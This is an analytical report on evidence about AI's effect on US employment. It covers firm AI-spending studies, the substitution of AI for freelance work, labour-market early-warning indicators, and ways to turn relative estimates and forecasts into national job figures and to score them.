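The study is good evidence that small firms that start spending heavily on AI tend to grow quickly afterwards, and it counts against the idea that such firms are typically shrinking their workforces. It does not show that AI caused the growth. Kharazian and colleagues argue that the contrast between high and low spenders strengthens their interpretation, but treating that contrast as the effect of spending more would require the strong parallel trends assumption, and the two groups are very different kinds of firm.

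The result does not necessarily contradict the fall in technical hiring that Raymond and Dillon found at Copilot adopters. Those firms were far larger and may respond differently to cheaper software development.

Ramp sells spending software, including tools for tracking AI costs, so it benefits when businesses buy AI and want to monitor the cost. Two of the study's three authors work at Ramp and the third works at Revelio Labs. They advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, advice that goes further than their evidence. But Ramp has also published findings that AI companies would not welcome, such as falling prices and the lack of autonomous use. A bigger problem is that outside researchers cannot easily rerun the study, because the firms' payment records are private.

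### Freelancers and AI

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens uses Ramp data to study freelance labour, which firms can cut quickly. The study covers firms that were paying freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. It groups them into four by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces, then compares the groups before and after ChatGPT's release. It counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending, because payments for Google's and Microsoft's AI products were hard to identify.

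By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending on freelancers had fallen by 15 percentage points more at the firms that had relied on them most than at those that had relied on them least, and the share spent on AI had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens divides the change in AI spending by the change in freelance spending and reports that the most reliant firms added about 3 cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut from freelance work, though the rounded figures above give closer to 5 cents. The next most reliant group added 30 cents per dollar cut.

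The 3-cent figure attributes the whole relative fall in freelance spending to AI, so it doesn't mean that 3 cents of AI can do a dollar's worth of freelance work. If half of the fall would have happened anyway, because projects ended or firms hired permanent staff, the ratio would be 6 cents. Some decline was likely even without AI, since Stevens sorted firms by their freelance spending in the second quarter of 2022, and firms with unusually high spending in one quarter tend to spend less later. Stevens acknowledges that spending at the most reliant firms was already higher in late 2021 than in the baseline period.

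As Stevens notes, the study also does not count the engineers and computing infrastructure that a firm may need to replace freelancers with in-house AI. Omitting Google and Microsoft lowers the AI total further.

The share of all spending in the data that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. Even if AI caused the entire decline in freelancing, most AI spending must have replaced something else or added to firms' costs. The study provides some evidence that firms replaced freelancers with AI, but how much they saved is very uncertain. Stevens also cautions that the study does not show whether total demand for labour fell.

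### What executives say they spend

The Atlanta Fed has tried to measure the costs that card and invoice records miss. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked US executives in March 2026 for their firm's total spending on AI, including software, hardware, training and support from IT staff. Average spending, weighted by employment, was $1,358 per employee in 2025 and was expected to be $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by private employment gives an expected total of about $280 billion.

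Few firms expected to spend close to the average of $2,068 per employee in 2026. More than half expected to spend $200 or less, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. The researchers capped the most extreme answers before calculating the average, which would otherwise be $3,108. Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee, compared with nearly $900 in manufacturing.

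AI spending is similarly uneven in Ramp's data. In October 2026, the median was $16.32 per employee a month, or $196 a year, which is close to the survey's figure for the typical firm. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because Ramp's median covers only firms that pay for AI and leaves out costs such as training. In the top 1% of firms, the median was $10,200 per employee a month, more than many employees earn. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp customers.

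This concentration is a problem for employment studies because dollar-weighted totals mostly describe a few technology and finance companies, while averages that count each firm equally mostly describe firms that spend very little. The high spenders in the Ramp employment study started at about $404 per employee a year, well above the typical firm but far below the companies that account for most AI revenue. Results for these high spenders may not show what happens when a firm spends as much on AI as on salaries.

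### What an ideal dataset would add

Some of these gaps are already closing. Ramp began tracking spending by department in November 2026, and found that engineering accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October. Customer support had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. With enough history, researchers could check whether support jobs fall at firms where the support department is buying the AI. An ideal dataset would also include:

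| Addition | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Tokens, active users and prices | Separating heavier use from changes in price or billing |
| The product and model in use each month | Estimating the effects of chat assistants and agents separately |
| Free tools, AI bundled with other software and purchases outside Ramp | Correcting adoption dates and finding AI users in the comparison group |
| Payroll records of hires and departures | Measuring hiring directly instead of inferring it from online profiles |
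| Funding rounds and hiring plans | Testing whether AI spending rises because a firm is about to expand |
| Firms that close or stop using Ramp | Including adopters that failed |

Better records alone would not remove selection. Researchers would also need contract dates, like those in the GitHub study, or price changes that affected some firms and not others. For example, if one supplier cut its prices and its rivals didn't, its existing customers could use more AI for the same money. Comparing their hiring with hiring by the rivals' customers would measure the effect of cheaper AI, if the two sets of firms would otherwise have hired at the same pace.

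## Early-warning indicators and forecasts

Careful studies of AI and jobs usually describe events that are a year or two old. Raymond and Dillon's estimates, for example, end in December 2024. Several groups therefore publish monthly series that might show an effect before it reaches total employment, and executives, researchers and AI companies publish forecasts. Few of these series and forecasts have a long enough record to show how often they are wrong.

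### What makes an indicator useful

A leading indicator is a series that tends to move before the outcome of interest does. Hiring is a natural candidate for headcount, because a firm that hires less shrinks only gradually. Five tests show whether an indicator is any good:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Lead time | How long before the outcome does the indicator move? |
| False alarms | How often does it signal an effect that isn't there? |
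| Missed alarms | How often does an effect arrive without a signal? |
| Revisions | How much do later data change the first reading? |
| Publication delay | How long after the month ends does the reading appear? |

An indicator's warning time is its lead over employment minus its publication delay. A series that moves three months before employment but is published two months late gives one month's warning.

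False alarms are more common than most readers of monthly statistics expect. Suppose an indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. If the months are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in two years is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} = 0.71$$

Monthly hiring figures are rarely independent, because one weak month tends to follow another. Separate false alarms are therefore less frequent, but each lasts longer and looks more convincing.

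The meaning of an alarm also depends on how likely an effect was beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is currently reducing employment, and that the indicator would detect this 60% of the time. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.57$$

So even a fairly good indicator would be wrong in more than four out of ten alarms.

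Revisions can change a reading after people have acted on it. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs that month. The same jobs report also cut 78,000 jobs from the totals for September and October. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, which *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000. One economist quoted in that article called the report "awesomely strong", while another, quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026), called it "a shocker". If economists disagree this much about the whole labour market, a single month's figures are unlikely to show clearly how AI is affecting part of it.

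### Hires and job-finding

The hires rate is the number of people hired in a month as a share of employment. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports a US hires rate of 3.4% for October 2026, unchanged from September. A month earlier, *Job Openings Are Rising, but Hiring Is the Slowest Since 2013* (Ehsan, 2026) described hiring as the slowest in over a decade.

A low hires rate isn't necessarily a warning about AI, because hiring also depends on how many people leave their jobs. When total employment barely changes, hires roughly equal departures. In October, 2.1% of workers quit and employers laid off another 1%, which together account for 3.1 points of the 3.4% hires rate. Employers are hiring few people largely because few are leaving. Workers may be staying put because they see fewer openings elsewhere, and AI could be one reason for that, but the hires rate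 isn't enough to tell whether it is.

Job-finding rates in particular occupations are more informative. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic used the US household survey, which interviews the same people in successive months, to count how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job. About 2% a month started one in occupations with no measured AI exposure, and that rate stayed stable. The rate in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

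The result comes from a different dataset and fits the decline in hiring that other studies found, but it could still be a false alarm. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that surveys often mismeasure job changes, and that young people who were not hired may have kept their old jobs, found different ones or returned to school.

#### What the unemployment rate would miss

Massenkoff and McCrory's main outcome is unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, compared with workers who have no exposure. They found no significant difference since late 2022. They estimate that their method could detect an increase of about 1 percentage point relative to the unexposed group. If unemployment among exposed workers doubled, as national unemployment did in the 2007–2009 recession, it would rise from 3% to 6%, which the method should detect.

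The method would miss a rise in unemployment somewhat smaller than one percent of the most exposed quarter of the US labour force. That one percent is about 430,000 people, since 6.9 million unemployed at a rate of 4.0% implies a labour force of about 172 million. The method would also miss a rise that affected exposed and unexposed workers equally, because the comparison would subtract it.

### Young workers' employment

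The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a monthly dashboard built on ADP payroll records. At launch, its data ran to April 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 3.8% a year since November 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but had grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Among workers of all ages, employment had grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed.

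The July update makes it possible to check whether the decline among young workers is speeding up. The table gives annual employment growth at ages 22 to 25:

| | Since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Gap | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |
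| Gap | 5.2 points | 4.2 points |

Employment in exposed jobs fell faster in the past year than before, so an alarm based on those jobs alone would signal a worsening problem. But the gap between exposed jobs and the least exposed ones narrowed, because young workers in the least exposed jobs also did worse. The gap is the better guide to AI's effect, since it removes a slowdown that affects all young people. However, the least exposed fifth had only 6.4% of employment in the sample, so a few large employers could have shifted the gap.

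The dashboard's data lag by a few months at most. It covers a fixed set of 25,000 firms with payroll records throughout a five-year window, so it leaves out start-ups and firms that close. The window moves forward each month, which changes the set of firms and can change past growth rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the dashboard measures a correlation, not a causal effect of AI.

Graduates' first jobs might give an earlier signal, since graduates are looking for work when firms decide whom to hire. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. Tracking only unemployment would miss such moves, which may be one reason Fairlie and Wu found no significant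 rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026.

### Job postings

Job postings can change before hiring does, and websites can count them daily. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, compared changes in US postings with occupations' exposure to AI. Postings fell most in the most exposed occupations between May 2022 and May 2026, but those occupations generally had the largest increases between May 2025 and May 2026.

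Job postings for software developers can appear to show a recovery or a collapse, depending on the start date. By June 2026, they had risen by almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, while postings overall had fallen by 7%. But developer postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that autonomous agents may have shifted AI from destroying jobs to creating them. That is possible, but the occupations where postings fell most also had the most room to recover, with or without AI. The recovery also favoured experienced workers. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in developer postings, and jobs with AI in the title, some of them also senior, made up 37%. Total postings could therefore rise while beginners found it harder to get a first job.

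The rebound may be consistent with Borri and colleagues' finding that companies with high agentic betas advertised fewer jobs after September 2025. They compared listed companies with one another, while Indeed compares occupations across all the employers that advertise on its site. Still, postings are an unreliable early warning when two reasonable ways of grouping them give opposite results.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

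Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that, by Challenger's count, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. The total for the year reached 142,393, up 160% from the same period of 2025.

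A series that can rise sixteenfold in a month is a poor early-warning indicator. A few companies probably caused most of the increase. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies and 5,711 at insurers. Procter & Gamble had just announced plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and its home state, Ohio, accounted for 15,790 of the month's cuts. The report counts planned cuts in the month a company announces them, even if the jobs disappear over several years.

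AI's share of announced job cuts is misleading too. It reached 21% for the first eleven months of 2026, but total cuts had fallen by 41% from the year before, mostly because government cuts fell by 92%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI-related cuts would have made up 12% of it.

AI-related layoff announcements are also a small share of all layoffs. They have averaged about 13,000 a month, while a layoff rate of 1% means that US employers lay off roughly 1.6 million people a month. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it to avoid bad publicity. More importantly, most studies that find an effect on jobs find it in reduced hiring, which a count of layoffs cannot detect. The count does show which industries are citing AI. Challenger noticed that they now include insurers and makers of consumer goods as well as technology firms,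 according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

### Exposure and economy-wide trackers

Anthropic's measure of observed exposure tracks AI use, so in principle it could rise before employment falls. The measure gives full weight to tasks that people automate with Claude and half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person who stays involved. If automated tasks take up 40% of an occupation's working time and assisted tasks another 20%, its exposure is roughly 50%. In the first published results, computer programmers scored 75% and data entry keyers 67%, while 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero.

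Nobody yet knows how long employment takes to respond to a rise in this score, or whether it responds at all. Massenkoff and McCrory found that official projections of job growth to 2034 were 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure. They also report that past official projections added little to a simple extrapolation of earlier trends, so agreement with the latest ones is weak support for the score. They cite a theory by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment changes only once AI can help with every task in a job. If Gans and Goldfarb are right, exposure could rise for years with no effect before employment changes suddenly.

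Stanford's other tracker covers twelve national data series that could show whether AI is transforming the economy. The lab defines such a transformation as explosive growth driven by capital that replaces labour. In May 2026, seven series showed no evidence of this, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. The lab does not consider the twelve series together decisive.

One of the two strong signals is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. That share was rising long before generative AI existed, so it is a poor early warning of AI's effects. Calling it a strong signal is still reasonable if the question is whether the economy is moving in the direction that an AI transformation would produce. By contrast, growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, has stayed within its recent range.

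The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for changes in employment, unemployment and the mix of occupations. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's 14 October analysis found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. Shifts in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

This is good evidence against a large, general displacement of workers, but much weaker evidence against an effect on beginners. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in November 2022, and roughly 58% of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs, the size found in the ADP study, would remove about 0.8% of all jobs. It would change the exposed occupations' share of total employment by only about 0.3 percentage points, which ordinary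 changes in the economy could easily hide, so the Yale and Stanford results are compatible.

General labour-market indicators help separate an AI effect from a slump. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, tracks unemployment claims, payrolls, postings, firms' hiring plans and several other series. In late October they looked stronger than in the summer but weaker than in September. A fall in hiring for AI-exposed jobs would be more suggestive of an AI effect if these series were improving that month.

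### Is slow hiring the first sign?

In late 2026, the most prominent claim of an early signal concerns people whom firms never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

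The fall of 700,000 is a measured change. The remaining 800,000 or so are jobs that the trend predicted but that never existed, so that part of the shortfall depends on the trend being right. If the trend overstates annual growth in white-collar employment after 2019 by about 0.7 percentage points, the whole shortfall disappears. Slower growth was likely for reasons unrelated to AI. Rainey notes that the labour force shrank by 1 million in the past year, and an economist quoted by Carbonaro blames an ageing workforce and lower immigration. The report also cites higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

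Entry-level job postings give the AI explanation some support. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of all postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed. A general shortage of workers would not obviously produce this pattern, though remote work might.

The October data on openings point the other way. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two sectors that employ many people in exposed jobs. Irwin treats this as a sign of resilience. But openings don't always lead to hires, and the overall hires rate did not change. The case for AI as the main cause of slow hiring will be weaker if firms fill these openings over the winter with beginners as well as experienced staff, and stronger if the openings stay unfilled or go mostly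 to experienced people.

### From a relative effect to a job total

Suppose a study finds that AI reduced employment in exposed occupations by 5% relative to other occupations. It is tempting to multiply 5% by the number of exposed workers and report the result as jobs lost. The calculation assumes that AI had no effect on the comparison occupations. In general,

$$\text{national change} = s\beta + c$$

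where $s$ is the exposed occupations' share of employment, $\beta$ is the estimated relative effect and $c$ is AI's effect on employment in the comparison occupations. Difference-in-differences estimates $\beta$. It cannot estimate $c$, because it subtracts everything that happens to the comparison group.

If exposed occupations make up 40% of employment, the same estimate fits very different national totals:

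| What AI does | Exposed jobs | Comparison jobs | Estimated effect | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect on comparison jobs | −5% | 0% | −5% | −2% |
| Pushes workers into comparison jobs | −3% | +2% | −5% | 0% |
| Also reduces spending across the economy | −7% | −2% | −5% | −4% |
| Creates demand for comparison jobs | 0% | +5% | −5% | +3% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. Rainey credits heavy investment in AI for growth in US manufacturing, which added 13,000 jobs in November. Many of those jobs are in occupations with low exposure to AI, so AI investment widens the measured gap by adding jobs to the comparison group.

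#### Competition between firms

Comparisons between firms have the same problem, because adopters and non-adopters often compete for customers. Suppose a firm with AI wins a contract from a firm without it. The losing firm cuts 10 jobs, and the winner hires 8 people to do the same work. In a comparison of the two, AI appears to raise employment at the adopter by 18 jobs relative to its rival, although the two firms together employ 2 fewer people. The growth that Kharazian and colleagues found at heavy AI spenders is therefore compatible with a fall in total employment.

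If a large firm adopts AI and hires fewer programmers, a start-up may find it easier to recruit them. A study that follows only existing firms, as the ADP study does, would count the jobs lost at the large firm but miss those gained at the start-up.

#### Demand

AI's effect on an industry also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If AI raises output per worker by $a$ percent and firms pass the saving on in lower prices, employment changes by roughly

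$$(\varepsilon - 1) \times a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage increase in sales for each 1% fall in price. With a productivity gain of 10%, employment falls by about 5% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and rises by about 5% if it is 1.5. A single firm usually faces a higher $\varepsilon$ than its industry does, because it can take customers from rivals. Estimates for individual adopters can therefore be more favourable than the effect on the industry.

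For example, EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks a team of about 10 with AI could do much of the analysis that roughly 35 staff did during Furman's tenure. Furman was describing what AI can do, not predicting how many people the council would employ. Another former council economist, Casey Mulligan, said that AI tools built for two federal offices increased the demand for economists. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that its exposure scores don't account for how demand responds.

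#### A tempting multiplication

The relative estimate from the ADP data can easily be turned into a national headline figure. About 166 million people in the United States have jobs, so the shortfall calculated above for young workers, 0.8% of all jobs, would come to about 1.3 million. AI may not have caused all of that shortfall, and the payroll sample may not represent the country well. Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall, the figure would overstate the number of people out of work, because it ignores those who did not get exposed jobs but found others.

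### From one tool to the next

A forecast also needs an assumption about future tools. A simple forecast of AI's effect on total employment multiplies four quantities:

$$\text{adoption} \times \text{effect per adopter} \times \text{share that has arrived} \times (1 - \text{offset})$$

The fall in employment caused by AI agents can be forecast by multiplying four numbers: the share of employment at firms using agents, the share of jobs lost at those firms, the share of that loss that occurs within the forecast period, and the share of lost jobs that workers do not regain elsewhere. The third number allows for lags. Suppose one forecaster expects 40% of employment to be at firms using agents, a 2% loss at those firms, half of it within the forecast period, and 80% of the lost jobs to be regained elsewhere. The forecast is a fall of 0.08%. Another forecaster expects 70% of employment to be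 at such firms, an 8% loss, 90% of it within the period, and no jobs regained, which gives a fall of about 5%. Existing studies cannot exclude either set of assumptions, yet the second forecast is about 60 times as large as the first.

Most of the evidence on the second term comes from chat assistants and autocomplete. Raymond and Dillon's Copilot estimates, for instance, are for a product that could not complete a programming task unattended. Agents might reduce hiring by more because they replace more of a junior developer's work, or by less if they make new software so cheap that firms start more projects. The reversal in Indeed's postings is a reason not to assume that even the sign of the effect will carry over to agents.

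### Published forecasts

In the most systematic forecast, reported by Barrero and colleagues, US executives expect AI to lower headcount at their own firms by an average of 1.2% over three years and to raise productivity by 2.25%. Together these imply about 1% more output, so executives expect to use more than half of the productivity gain to employ fewer people than they otherwise would.

A 1.2% fall in the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs would mean 1.6 million fewer jobs, or about 45,000 a month. Economists' forecast for November 2026 was off by 96,000. The decline that executives expect could therefore continue for a long time without standing out in the monthly payroll figures. The national total could also be different, because executives were describing their own firms and not other firms that might hire the people they don't.

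Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount. That would be a decline of about 13% a year if it were steady. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations in the ADP data has fallen by 3.8% a year, which would add up to 18% over five years. The two groups of jobs are not identical and the decline need not be steady, so the prediction could still come true by 2030, but it would require a sharp acceleration that the available data do not show.

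The prediction is also hard to judge right or wrong. Amodei said that AI "could" have this effect, which remains true whatever happens, and he did not define an entry-level job. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, gave a warning with a clearer deadline. Fairlie and Wu quote his worry that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment rate "in years", even without a recession. They found no spike that summer, though Fink had expressed a concern without giving a probability.

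Earlier predictions about technology and trade give reason for caution. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a well-known study that identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Readers had treated a measure of which jobs employers could move as a forecast of which jobs they would move, and it is easy to make the same mistake with AI exposure scores.

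Economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports eliminated, so a forecast of how many job losses AI will cause could also remain in dispute long after its deadline.

### A workable procedure

Researchers can make indicators and forecasts more reliable by deciding how to judge them before the results arrive. Massenkoff and McCrory published their method before any clear effect had appeared, so that later changes to it would be visible. The next step would be to publish thresholds as well. On the Stanford dashboard, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers has grown by about 6 points a year since 2022, so the threshold for an acceleration might be growth of more than 8 points in a year.

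Researchers should then apply each threshold to years before generative AI existed, because some rules that look sensible today would have raised false alarms. For example, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* applied today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and estimated relative losses for young workers similar to the recent loss. A rule based on young workers' relative losses would need a second condition, such as stable employment among older workers in the same industries.

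Combining indicators reduces false alarms, sometimes without making real effects harder to detect. Suppose that each indicator has a 5% monthly false-alarm rate and a 60% chance of detecting a real effect in any month, and that everything is independent:

| Rule for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in two years | Chance of detecting a real effect when checked |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator, one month | 71% | 60% |
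| One indicator, two months in a row | 5% | 36% |
| Two of three indicators, same month | 16% | 65% |

The two-of-three rule is better than a single indicator on both counts. The benefit is smaller in practice, because a general hiring slump would affect postings, hires and young workers' employment together. Researchers should choose series that are likely to err for different reasons. A payroll series, a household survey and a record of AI use would be better than three series from ADP.

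Forecasts should also treat each tool version separately. A forecaster could give one range for chat assistants, based on existing studies, and a wider one for agents. Evidence on firms' use of agents would change only the range for agents. When a new kind of tool appears, its range should start wide, even if the estimates for earlier tools were precise.

Finally, forecasts should be scored, which requires outcomes that people can observe. The executives' 1.2% can't be scored as it stands, because nobody will observe what their headcount would have been without AI. A forecast of the gap in the Stanford dashboard in April 2027 could be scored. For forecasts stated as probabilities, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that before summer 2026 one forecaster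 had put the chance of a significant rise in graduate unemployment at 70% and another at 20%. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise, so the first would score 0.49 and the second 0.04. Researchers should also compare each forecaster with a simple extrapolation of past trends, which official job projections have barely beaten.

Building a useful record will take longer than a year or two. An indicator with an underlying false-alarm rate of 15% a month, three times the rate in the examples above, would have about an 11% chance of producing at most one false alarm in its first 24 months.
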